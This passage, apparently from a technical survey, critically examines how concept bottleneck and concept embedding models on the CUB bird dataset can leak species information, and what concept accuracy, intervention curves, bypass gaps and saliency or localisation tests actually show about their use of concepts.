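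For this, the hybrid CBM had to be trained with a heavy penalty for label errors made when all the concepts have their true values. Large hybrid CBMs trained without the penalty barely responded to corrections on the reduced list, and the same was true of logit CBMs and CEMs that weren't trained with corrections. All of them responded on the full list of 112 concepts, though some only weakly. Leakage therefore doesn't always prevent useful corrections, but it often does when concepts are missing and the model hasn't been trained to use corrections.

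The effect of a correction also depends on where the extra information is. In a hybrid CBM, correcting a concept score doesn't change the 500 extra numbers, but in an ordinary jointly trained CBM, the leaked information is inside the concept scores, so a correction erases it. Espinosa Zarlenga saw this on a dataset of animal photographs with only 9 of its 85 concepts. With the penalty, the joint CBM started out more accurate than the independent one, but its accuracy fell as it received corrections.

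The evidence for localization is weaker than the evidence for sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that the penalty produces sufficiency, but his proof assumes localization. He suggests that localization follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a supplied value is simpler than storing it again elsewhere. To support this, he trained an ordinary network while overwriting 22 of its units with the true concepts, without penalising it for wrong concepts. The units came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 81%, well above chance but far below the concept models' 94%. The result also doesn't rule out copies of the concepts elsewhere in the network.

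He also argues that the hybrid CBM uses concepts much as a model without leakage does. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting values, and 2.0 for a hybrid CBM trained without the penalty. But 500 small weights can have a larger combined effect than five large ones. If five concepts each add 2 to a species' score and 500 unnamed numbers each add 0.1, the concepts contribute 10 and the unnamed numbers 50. The unnamed numbers also have no fixed range, so a small weight on one of them may have a large effect.

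Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that no model can fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing, whether or not it leaks. This is true if the explanation must settle which species is in the photograph, since 22 concepts don't do that, but not if it only has to account for the model's decision. The independent CBM computes its label from 22 named scores alone, so those scores account for the whole step from concepts to label, including its many mistakes. In the hybrid CBM, the named scores account for an unknown share of that step, which one could estimate by replacing the 500 numbers with their averages and counting how many predictions stay the same.

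## What does high accuracy on CUB show about the use of concepts?

Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model has 500 values that aren't tied to named concepts, so information can bypass the concepts. On CUB, even a model without such a side channel can predict nearly every concept correctly without detecting any of them, by recognising the species and outputting the concept labels assigned to that species.

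### Filling in the concepts from the species

Whenever a network that works by lookup has the species right, it has all 112 concepts right too, including the colour of legs that a branch hides. When it has the species wrong, it copies another species' labels, and most of those are right as well, because the birds it confuses tend to look alike. If it names the right species in a share $a$ of the photographs, and its wrong answers differ from the right species in $d$ concepts on average, then

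$$\text{concept error} = (1-a) \cdot \frac{d}{112}$$

Koh and colleagues' concept network got 3.4% of the concept labels wrong, and their independently trained concept bottleneck model (CBM) got 24.0% of the species wrong. A lookup table would match both figures if $d$ were 16. Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM) that each got about 5% of the concept labels wrong. A lookup table would match that if $d$ were 21 for the CBM and 25 for the CEM. The networks' concept accuracy therefore can't rule out that they work by lookup, though it doesn't prove that they do.

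Concept labels can identify every species only if no two species have the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues call the lists of labels unique, but Kazhdan and colleagues' logistic regression reached 96.4% accuracy, which left some doubt. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which ranks the concepts so that a person can correct the most informative ones first, gives better evidence. It reports 100% species accuracy on CUB with all 112 concepts, apparently each set to its label. Parisini and colleagues also reached 100% with the true concept values, so all 200 lists must be distinct.

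### How good is always answering "absent"?

A model that answers "absent" to everything doesn't need the photograph at all. One can estimate its accuracy from Chen and colleagues' ranking, which lists the mutual information between each concept and the species. The species determines each class-level label completely, so this number is simply the label's entropy. With natural logarithms, a concept that is present in a share $p$ of the photographs has the entropy

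$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An entropy of 0.50, for example, means the concept is present in either 20% or 80% of the photographs. Converting the entropies of all 112 concepts in this way shows that the more common answer is right about 82% of the time on average.

For at least one concept, the more common answer is "present". The lowest entropy in the ranking is 0.159, which means that the concept is present either 3.7% or 96.3% of the time. It must be 96.3%, because Koh and colleagues removed concepts that were present in fewer than 10 of the 200 species. The concept is probably "black eye", the only eye colour left on the list. Always answering "absent" is therefore right at most 81% of the time, and a little less often if other concepts are also present in most species.

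A concept accuracy of about 80% means very little. In one experiment, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how a concept bottleneck model could compute its concept scores. The model then identified the right species in only 3.4% of photographs, but its concept accuracy was still 81.6%.

The same frequencies imply that two species picked at random differ in about 30 concepts. Species that a network confuses should differ in fewer, so the values of 16 to 25 that the lookup needs are plausible.

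Saralajew and colleagues also argue that concept accuracy can be too high. A detector that reproduced the workers' answers for each photograph would match the class-level labels only about 82% of the time, so they conclude that a model can score far above this only by using cues to the species. This is convincing when a bird's legs are hidden, but too strong in general, because the workers make mistakes. A detector that correctly detects a black crown the worker overlooked will match the class-level label but not the worker's answer.

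Rounding the CEM's scores to yes or no gave answers that differed from the closest of the 200 lists in only 4 of the 112 concepts on average. The workers' answers differ from the list for the bird's own species in about 20, although another species' list may sometimes be closer. For most photographs, the CEM's output is thus close to a species' complete list, even though few photographs show every part of the bird.

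### What can the workers' answers support?

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much species accuracy the concepts can account for by training classifiers on the per-image concept labels instead of the photographs. The best classifier, a small neural network, predicted the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs, ahead of a logistic regression and a set of decision trees. Guessing would achieve 0.5%, while common CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. Keeping only the answers that workers had rated "definitely" lowered the classifiers' accuracy because it removed too much information.

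Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference point rather than a ceiling, partly because the labels are noisy. Independent errors would not lower the accuracy this far. Suppose two species differ in ten concepts and each answer independently has an 18% chance of contradicting the class-level label. The answers would then fit the wrong species better only about 1% of the time, because about half of the ten would have to be wrong at once. The real disagreements probably come in groups, since a branch that hides the tail affects every tail concept, and a worker who calls a brown bird buff may do so for its back, wings and belly. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species to learn these patterns from. More careful annotation could raise the reference point considerably.

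Another reason is that yes-or-no labels leave out differences of degree. Two bellies can both count as yellow even though one is much brighter, and a concept score can legitimately reflect this. But graded scores explain only a small part of the gap. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a CBM on the per-image labels, a probe could predict the species from its concept scores with 57.2% accuracy. After they rounded the scores to yes or no, the probe was still 52.1% accurate. So the CBM's yes-or-no answers contained more information about the species than the workers' yes-or-no answers did.

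This too has an innocent explanation, because a network that learns from thousands of answers can average out individual mistakes, so its answers may be more consistent than any single worker's. It may also have learned to recognise the species and give typical answers for it. Either would raise the accuracy above 37.5%, so a score above that figure doesn't show which one happened.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested models on the kind of label they had not been trained on. The CBM trained on per-image labels matched 80% of the workers' answers and 84% of the class-level labels. The researchers take such figures as a sign that the two kinds of label are largely consistent, but the figures are weak evidence for this because always answering "absent" would match up to about 76% of the workers' answers and 81% of the class-level labels.

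### Can the scores reproduce the model's answers?

The probe on the CBM's scores is part of a larger test of whether a model's displayed concept scores are enough to reproduce its species predictions. For each model, Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the species from the scores alone. The bypass gap is the model's species accuracy minus the probe's accuracy. They also trained a second probe for the CEM, on its concept vectors.

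| Trained on | Model | Own species accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level labels | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 |
| Class-level labels | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 |
| Per-image labels | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 |
| Per-image labels | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 |

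A gap is expected for the CEM, since it was built to pass on more than its scores. A linear probe on its vectors does about as well as the CEM itself, so the missing information is in the vectors and can be recovered linearly. The gap is largest with per-image labels, where a person who saw only the CEM's yes-or-no concepts could account for a species accuracy of 38.8% rather than 67.5%.

The CBM's gap of 3.6 points needs a different explanation, because the CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores and nothing can bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues first describe the gap as a sign that the CBM depends on something besides its concepts, but they acknowledge that it may arise because the CBM trained its label predictor together with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards. If so, the 3.6 points are a rough guide to the method's error. That error could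 account for about half of the CEM's gap of 7.2 points, but hardly any of the 15.3 points.

A small gap doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a CEM might get the same information from its vectors and make little use of the scores.

With class-level labels, rounding the scores barely lowers accuracy. Rounding is a common remedy for leakage, but on CUB the pattern of 112 yes-or-no values already identifies the species.

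### Shrinking the visible patch

The bypass gap can't reveal how information about the species gets into the scores in the first place. Saralajew and colleagues studied this by changing one part of a model at a time. They identified four possible routes:

- The network can use the whole image to score a concept that concerns only one part of the bird.
- All concepts can share one internal representation, so that information useful for one affects the others.
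- A score can rise because the network's activations are large overall, and not because they match the concept. In an ordinary CBM, the size of the vectors explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores.
- Joint training rewards scores that help to predict the species.

To control the first route, they used BagNets, image networks in which each feature depends on a small square of the image. The largest square was 33 × 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. The model compares every patch with a learned vector for each concept, and the concept's score is the best match anywhere in the photograph. The model scales all the vectors to the same length so that only their direction matters. A linear probe then predicts the species from only the 112 scores. All the models in the table used class-level labels and had a separate representation for each concept.

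| Visible to each feature | Trained on | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts | 95.8% | 0.93 | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts | 90.4% | 0.83 | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts | 84.0% | 0.80 | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts | 76.2% | 0.74 | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 0.72 | 55.0% |

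Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the species comes from beyond a local patch. That is consistent with a network that scores "grey legs" from the whole bird. But some concepts, such as whether a bird is duck-like or what its main colour is, can't be judged from 2% of the picture. Concept accuracy fell along with species accuracy, and the network with the smallest patches was less accurate on concepts than always answering "absent" would be. A perfectly grounded model would also become worse at recognising species if it could no longer detect its concepts.

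The largest drop, from 72% to 43%, also coincides with a change of network. The model that sees the whole image is a ResNet50, a standard image network that differs from a BagNet in more than patch size. Saralajew and colleagues therefore don't claim to have measured exactly how much each route contributes. The three BagNets are more alike, and species accuracy still fell from 43% to 16% between them, so patch size clearly matters, though it is less certain how much of the first drop it explains.

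They also note that 42.8% is close to the reference of 37.5%, as one would expect if the scores now contained only what the concepts express. However, the reference comes from per-image labels, while the 42.8% comes from a different kind of label. The same BagNet trained on per-image labels reached only 25.2%, so the closeness of the first two figures may be a coincidence.

The evidence on joint training is cleaner because the network stayed the same. When Saralajew and colleagues added the species to the training objective, the scores predicted the species more accurately (55%, up from 43%) but the concepts less accurately (71%, down from 90%). The fall in concept accuracy probably overstates how much concept information was lost. Always answering "absent" would have been more than 71% accurate, but the scores' AUC of 0.72 shows that they still distinguished somewhat between present and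 absent concepts. The cut-off between yes and no must therefore have been badly placed. The effect also depends on the balance between the two objectives. The jointly trained CBM from the earlier table, for which concept errors were weighted three times as heavily as species errors, had a concept accuracy of 94.8%.

Giving all concepts one shared representation lowered both accuracies. Species accuracy fell from 72% to 65% with the ResNet50, and from 43% to 21% with the largest BagNet. In this design, one patch can match two concepts only if their learned vectors are nearly the same, so it is hard for a patch to match both the colour and the pattern of a wing. Ordinary CBMs may still pass information through a shared representation, but this experiment can't show that they do.

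Restricting the patch doesn't ensure that the network uses the right patch. In localisation tests, Saralajew and colleagues found that many scores for other body parts came from the head.

### Random words as concepts

A large enough set of Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts preserved most of the useful information in handwritten digits, and random words can do the same on CUB. Vision-language models can score how well any text fits an image, so researchers can use any words as concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compares bird descriptions written by the language model GPT-3 with random combinations of one to five English words. Classification of CUB's birds was as accurate with the random words as with the descriptions when 512 concepts were used, but much less accurate when only 64 were used.

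The number of concepts matters because each score is a weighted sum of the network's features. Let $a$ be the $n$ features of an image, $\Theta$ a matrix of random weights with one row for each of $K$ concepts, and $s = \Theta a$ the scores. If $K$ is at least $n$, then $\Theta$ almost certainly has rank $n$, and the scores determine the features exactly:

$$a = (\Theta^\top \Theta)^{-1}\Theta^\top s$$

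A linear label predictor can therefore recover the original features from the concepts and use them to classify the bird. Using fewer concepts than features loses some information, but often too little to affect accuracy. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) cite work in which about half as many concepts as features was enough to preserve accuracy.

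*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that add concepts to an already trained network. On CUB and two other datasets, models using learned concepts were only marginally more accurate than models using the same number of random projections.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) describes a model that uses an object detector to label concepts automatically. The original procedure assigns each concept to particular classes and looks for it only in images of those classes. When De Santis and colleagues used random words as the concepts, the model came close to the ordinary network's accuracy of 76.7% with only one or two concepts per decision. If a concept can be marked present only in photographs of one species, its label identifies that species. When the team instead looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for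 both real and random concepts.

De Santis and colleagues also tested models at different numbers of contributing concepts. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign, and the number of contributing concepts is how many it takes, starting with the largest, to reach 95% of the total. Their own model names concepts that it finds in a trained network. It was more accurate with its real concepts than with random words when three to five concepts contributed, but the difference largely disappeared at ten or more. Accuracy is therefore better evidence for the concepts when a model may use only a few of them. Even then, models with random words were far more accurate than chance, so some leakage remained.

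These experiments don't apply directly to a standard CBM, which learns its 112 concepts from human labels. Each concept is present in at least 10 species, so none identifies a species by itself. A comparable test would be to give every species the concept labels of another species, chosen at random, and retrain the CBM. If it still recognised species about as well, its accuracy would depend little on what the concepts mean.

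### Comparing results between papers

Papers on CUB use very different numbers of concepts, which makes their accuracies hard to compare. Debole and colleagues listed the number of concepts for four methods and tested all four with the same 112 concepts. Label-free CBM and LaBo take their concepts from a language model and score them with a vision-language model. In these tests, F1 measures how well the models predicted the species.

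| Method | Concepts in the original version | Species F1 with the same 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 112 | 0.69 |
| Label-free CBM | 370 | 0.68 |
| VLG-CBM | 723 | 0.60 |
| LaBo | at least 2,000 | 0.27 |

The last three did worse than in their original papers. Debole and colleagues suspect that a larger list of concepts carries more information about the species, even if the concepts are meaningless. LaBo had another disadvantage because its image network was the only one not already trained to recognise CUB's species. Any concepts added to a network with that training can carry information it has already learned.

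The CBM in this comparison is close to a lookup table from species to concepts. Its image network outputs 200 numbers, one for each species, and a linear layer computes the 112 concept scores from them. Further training may have changed what the 200 numbers represent, but this model's concept scores were the most accurate in the comparison, as one would expect from a lookup table.

Lists of concepts generated by language models also include some that no photograph could show. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the published concepts for CUB. If the score for a bird's cry helps to identify the bird in a photograph, the score must measure something other than the cry.

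Labels from vision-language models can have the same weakness as class-level labels. To label concepts for one of their models, Debole and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether each concept was present, in a question that began by naming the species. The vision-language model could therefore answer from what it had learned about the species, without using the photograph.

Studies can also split the photographs into training and test sets differently. Chen and colleagues point out that the random split originally used for Sparse CBM, a model that relies on a few concepts per image, can let test photographs influence the choice of model. Picking the best of many versions by their results on test photographs inflates the reported accuracy. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the official split, Sparse CBM was 53.75% accurate.

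Even the official split doesn't guarantee comparable results. Chen and colleagues report 70.4% for an independently trained CBM and 69.9% for a sequentially trained one, while Koh and colleagues reported 76.0% and 75.7%. One possible reason is that Koh and colleagues retrained their final models on the validation photographs as well as the training ones. The difference of almost six points is about twice the 2.8-point lead that Chen and colleagues' own model had over the independent CBM.

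## Does correcting concepts on CUB test the explanation?

A model can predict nearly all of CUB's concept labels correctly without using those predictions to name the species, so researchers also test how the model responds when a person corrects its concepts. If the predicted species changes after somebody raises the "black crown" score, the prediction must depend on that score. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this an "operational test" of whether a model uses its concepts correctly.

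### How the corrections are made

In the standard version of the test, the expert is simulated. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who is always right by copying concept labels from the dataset into the model. They corrected all the concepts that belong to one question together, because an expert who names the colour of a wing also gives the answers for "black wing", "brown wing" and the other wing colours. They took the questions in random order and measured the species error as they went, which produced a curve from the model's ordinary error to its error with every question answered.

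The way to overwrite a score depends on what the label predictor receives. In an independently trained concept bottleneck model (CBM), the corrected score is 0 or 1. The sequential and joint models pass on logits, which have no fixed value for "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

| Training | A correction sets the score to | Species error before corrections | Effect of corrections |
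|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 or 1 | 24.0% | Largest improvement |
| Sequential | 5th or 95th percentile | 24.3% | Smaller improvement |
| Joint, with logits | 5th or 95th percentile | 19.9% | No improvement |
| Joint, with probabilities | 0 or 1 | 22.4% | Improvement |

The joint model with logits classified species most accurately without corrections, and it was the only model that corrections didn't help. Koh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the arbitrary percentiles. The independent model has an advantage when concepts are corrected, since its label predictor learned from true concept labels and receives the same kind of input after a correction.

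In a concept embedding model (CEM), a correction changes the mixing weight. If the model gives "black crown" a score of 0.1 and the crown is black, setting the score to 1 replaces the mixture with the vector for "present". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare CEMs for this by giving each concept its true value with 25% probability during training. CEMs gained far more from corrections with this training than without it, but it didn't help the other models.

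*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) objects that this procedure penalises a wrong species prediction equally no matter how many concepts are set to their true values, so it doesn't train a CEM to do better with more help. The paper instead trains its model on simulated series of corrections, and the model also learns which concept to request next. Such training probably makes a model more useful to an expert, but it also makes a good curve less surprising, because the model was trained for the test with the same kind of labels.

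### Choosing which concepts to correct

Correcting concepts at random wastes much of the expert's time. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing which concepts to correct. Halving the species error on CUB took 43 random corrections, but only 12 when they chose the most uncertain concepts, those with scores closest to 0.5. They estimate from CUB's records that a person needs about 0.7 seconds per concept, so each photograph would take roughly 30 seconds with random corrections and 8 seconds with the most uncertain concepts.

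The advantage of ordering by uncertainty shrinks when the expert answers whole questions, as people naturally would. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 questions in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. Shin and colleagues suggest that concepts from the same question add less information than concepts from different questions.

Chen and colleagues instead fix one order for all photographs, starting with concepts that reveal a lot about the species and overlap little with each other. In their analysis of the effort required, the expert works down the list and stops once the prediction is right, but recognizing a right prediction requires already knowing the species.

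When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the species error on CUB fell to 0%. On SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with concept labels for each image, the error in telling benign from malignant conditions stayed at about 29%. They attribute the remaining error partly to SkinCon's limited list of concepts. The 0% error on CUB also has a less favorable explanation.

### A bird classifier without concepts would improve too

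Once all 112 scores in a CBM have been overwritten, the label predictor receives nothing from the photograph. It receives only the species' list of class-level labels, which is the same for every photograph of that species and different from every other species' list. The curve would end at the same point even if the image network produced random scores, so its endpoint shows only that the label predictor can match 200 lists to 200 names.

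Far fewer than 112 corrections can be enough. Picking one of 200 equally likely species takes

$$\log_2 200 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, and a concept present in 18% of the species, which is fairly typical of CUB, supplies about 0.68 bits. Twelve such labels could identify the species without a photograph if they didn't overlap, but in practice they do, so it would take more. However, the model has usually narrowed the choice to a few species already, and choosing among four takes only 2 bits.

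The curve reveals little about the scores, as an invented example shows. An ordinary network outputs a probability for each species and has no concepts. Its "black crown" score is the total probability of all species whose list includes a black crown. When somebody corrects a concept, a simple rule removes every species whose list disagrees with the correction and chooses the most probable of the rest.

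Corrections never rule out the true species, because they come from its own list. A right answer therefore stays right, and the corrections rule out the wrong species one after another until the error reaches zero. With Koh and colleagues' ordinary network, the curve would start at an error of 17.5%, lower than that of any of their CBMs. Yet the explanation "this species, because of the black crown" would be false, since this model derives the crown color from the species.

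Correcting the most uncertain concepts first would also help the same model more than correcting concepts at random. Suppose it gives the true species a probability of 40% and a similar species 60%, and their lists differ in 16 concepts. The 96 concepts they share have scores of 0 or 1, while the other 16 have scores of 0.4 or 0.6. The most uncertain concept is therefore always one of those 16, and correcting it is enough to give the right answer. Random corrections would take between six and seven on average. A model that looked at crowns and wings might show the same pattern, so we can't tell from Shin and colleagues' result which kind of model they had.

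Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee that has the same limitation. If $Y$ is the species and $\tilde{C}^{(k)}$ is the set of concept values after $k$ corrections, they bound the probability of an error by

$$P_e(k) \le \frac{1}{2}\Big(H(Y) - I(Y; \tilde{C}^{(k)})\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2}}$$

The first term is half of the remaining uncertainty about the species, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the corrected values differ from the scores the label predictor was trained on. With 200 equally likely species and entropy in bits, the first term starts at 3.8, before the concepts provide any information. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until less than 2 bits of uncertainty remain. After that, it tightens as the concept values provide more information about the species, whether or not the original scores detected anything in the photograph.

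The test is still worth running, because some models fail it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' hybrid CBMs, which also pass unnamed numbers to the label predictor, were about as accurate on the concepts as the other models, but correcting their concepts had little effect. Explaining their output in terms of the named concepts would have been misleading. If a model passes, its label predictor responds to the concept values in the direction that matches the class-level labels. This is least informative for an independently trained CBM, whose label predictor learned from those same labels.

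### Correcting what is visible in the photograph

A person looking at a photograph can't correct the colour of a wing that is out of view. Koh and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they describe two different procedures. They write in the main text that they replaced a score only if the part was visible, but in the appendix that they set all concepts for hidden parts to 0.

Shin and colleagues selected photographs in which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have made no difference. When they set the concepts for hidden parts to 0, the error in predicting species rose to more than seven times its original level. They conclude that such concepts should not be set to 0, and give the example of the black tern, whose wings are black whether or not the photograph shows them. The result also means that the model had been assigning hidden parts the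 labels of their species, and that its label predictor relied on those labels.

Even an accurate correction of a visible part can make the model's species prediction worse. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show birds with black underparts, but a few show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model could identify the white-bellied birds when it wrongly predicted black underparts, but could misidentify them when it correctly predicted white. Correcting "black" to "white" might therefore turn a correct species prediction into a wrong one.

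Shin and colleagues also repeated the test with the per-image labels instead of majority voting. Corrections then increased the species error, and neither random corrections nor corrections of the most uncertain concepts reduced it at any point. Even when they always corrected the concept with the largest error, which requires knowing the labels in advance, the species error began to rise after about ten corrections.

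Saralajew and colleagues' results suggest why accuracy can fall when concepts are corrected. Their CBM trained on per-image labels identified the species correctly 58.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for their best classifier using only the workers' answers. Replacing the CBM's concept scores with those answers would therefore leave worse evidence about the species. The scores may contain cues to the species that are unrelated to the named concepts, but they may also average out the workers' mistakes. A drop in accuracy after correction therefore doesn't prove that the scores were unfaithful.

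Collins and colleagues found the same contrast with CEMs, which were markedly more accurate when corrected with species averages than with individual workers' answers. They had to choose a number to represent a worker's "probably", and the choice sometimes changed species accuracy dramatically. Accuracy also depended on whether they spread a worker's doubt over all possible beak shapes or only the plausible ones.

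They then made corrections using the probabilities they had collected from new participants. Some helped, but others turned a right answer into a wrong one, even when a procedure used the true species to pick the most helpful concept each time. Training the models on uncertain labels recovered part of the lost accuracy.

Corrections for individual images can work when the concepts determine the label. Koh and colleagues also trained CBMs to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using concepts that radiologists use for the grade, such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But some of the concept labels came from the diagnosis. For patients who had never shown definite arthritis, nobody had assessed most of the concepts, so the researchers filled them in as 0.

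### Wrong corrections

If correcting concepts improves accuracy because the model uses them, setting them to wrong values should reduce it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value and found that the accuracy of ordinary CBMs fell quickly. The accuracy of CEMs fell only after a few errors, and that of hybrid CBMs changed least.

They count the CEM's tolerance of wrong values as an advantage, since experts make mistakes. They suggest that the CEM tolerates these values because the vector for a wrong value still contains information about the species. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) treats a weak response to wrong values as a sign that information bypasses the concepts. When every correction was wrong, a CEM lost less accuracy than the paper's own model. The paper also reports that models responded more strongly to both right and wrong values when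 the evidence for each concept was concentrated in its own group of image filters. It notes that the larger capacity of its model's concept layer could also explain that model's stronger response.

Both views of the CEM can be right, depending on how many concept values are wrong. CUB's concepts overlap, so a model that relies entirely on them could in principle tolerate a mistake or two by using the others. But ordinary CBMs have little of this tolerance. Shin and colleagues report that a single wrong concept goes with a 25% increase in species error. If a CEM still recognises many birds when all 112 values are wrong, overlap among the concepts is not a plausible explanation. The information must come from the vectors, which the network computes from the photograph, and the displayed scores don't account for the answer.

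### A cleaner version on dSprites

On dSprites, a corrected value is exactly right for that image. No part is hidden, and no label comes from a vote over other images. The factors are also independent, so correcting the scale provides no information about the shape.

The experimenter can even calculate in advance how much each correction should help. Suppose the task is to name both the shape and the scale, and a CBM gets the shape right in 90% of images and the scale in 80%, with independent errors. A label predictor that follows the rule should then have the following accuracy:

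| Corrected concepts | Expected task accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 72% |
| Shape | 80% |
| Scale | 90% |
| Shape and scale | 100% |

If correcting the position changes the accuracy, the label predictor is using a concept that is not in the rule. If correcting the scale leaves the accuracy well below 90%, the label predictor probably relied on information in the scale score other than the scale itself, as one of Parisini and colleagues' two dSprites models seems to have done with its concepts. Nobody could make such a table for CUB, because nobody knows how much each concept should contribute to recognising a species.

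Even with perfect labels, a correction discards the score whose meaning is in doubt. Suppose most hearts in the training images are large, and the network has learned to give every large shape a high "heart" score. When the experimenter replaces a small heart's low score with the true value, the model predicts the right label. The curve rises even though the score measured size. Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish this intervention from editing the image and having the model recompute the score. Only editing the image can reveal that the "heart" score follows size.

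## Do concept scores follow the visible evidence?

To find out what a concept score is based on, researchers look for the image region that the score depends on, hide that region, or change one property of the bird and see which scores change.

### Where the evidence lies

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made saliency maps for individual concept scores of concept bottleneck models (CBMs) trained on CUB. If the score for wing pattern is based on the visible wing, its map should highlight the wing.

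They used three methods. The simplest measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, which is the gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. Integrated Gradients compares the photograph $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, for example random noise, and adds up the gradients on the way from one to the other. If $g_j$ is the score for concept $j$, pixel $i$ receives the value

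$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The maps for wing pattern covered the entire bird. For leg colour, none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Both results held for a jointly trained CBM and for an independently trained one, whose concept network was never trained to predict species. Both models had predicted the concepts in these photographs correctly, so their concept accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

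This evidence is suggestive, but it consists of a few example photographs, and nobody measured how far the maps missed. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to pixels, which may differ from the effect of removing the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. If they are right, a map may miss the leg even when the concept score depends on it.

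Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned the observation into a benchmark. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the benchmark checks whether the peak of each concept's map falls near the body part that CUB's workers marked. Most concepts of standard CBMs failed this check with each of the eight image networks on which the CBMs were built.

Even this test is hard to interpret for ordinary networks, because a unit in the top left corner of a deep network's last feature map can depend on the whole photograph. Its position doesn't show where its information came from. Saralajew and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the BagNet from their accuracy experiments. This network computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to the patch that produced it.

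Their measure is the percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), which is the share of peaks that lie near the right part. If $d_i$ is the distance from peak $i$ to the marked position of the part and there are $N$ peaks, then

$$\text{PCK}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[d_i < \alpha]$$

Saralajew and colleagues write that they divide the distance by the diagonal of the box around the bird, but their formula divides it by the image width of 224 pixels. Their threshold of $\alpha = 0.15$ is therefore about 34 pixels under the formula. A random point in the image would fall within that distance of a given part about 7% of the time, and less often if the part is near the edge of the image.

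They trained the same network once with class-level labels and once with per-image labels:

| Part that the concept describes | PCK, class-level labels | PCK, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the network found the head for head concepts but mostly missed the body for body concepts, because the highest-scoring patches often came from the head even when the concept had nothing to do with it. This problem is barely visible in the average over all concepts, which rises only from 0.42 to 0.48 when per-image labels replace class-level ones.

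Class-level labels explain why the network tends to use heads. Training never uses the positions of the parts, so the network can use whichever patch best predicts the label. When a photograph doesn't show the wing, the network can't predict the class-level label "brown wing" from a wing patch, but it can often predict it from the head, because heads are usually visible and differ a good deal between species. Per-image labels vary within a species, so the head predicts them less well.

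Per-image labels did not solve the problem, however. The values for tails and legs are about what random points would achieve. Saralajew and colleagues also ran a stricter test on pairs of concepts that apply the same description to different parts, such as "black wing" and "black crown". They tested whether the peak for one concept was closer to its own part than to the other concept's part. The network scored 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with per-image labels, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

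Some of that failure comes from the patches, because a square of brown feathers 33 pixels wide may not show whether it belongs to the wing or the back. A network that correctly detects brown feathers could therefore still point to the wrong part. The high PCK for heads is also easier to reach than it looks, because the beak, forehead, crown, eyes, nape and throat are so close together that a peak anywhere on the head tends to be near several of them.

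The test also counts only cases in which the concept was present, the part was visible, the worker was fairly certain and the network gave the right answer, so it can't show where false alarms come from. Saralajew and colleagues could run it only on the BagNet. The results therefore show what class-level labels encourage a network to do, but not which regions a standard CBM or a concept embedding model (CEM) uses.

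### Hiding the part

An experimenter can test any model by hiding part of the bird. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that each concept has a local region, the smallest set of pixels needed to fully predict it. A concept score that respects locality should depend only on those pixels.

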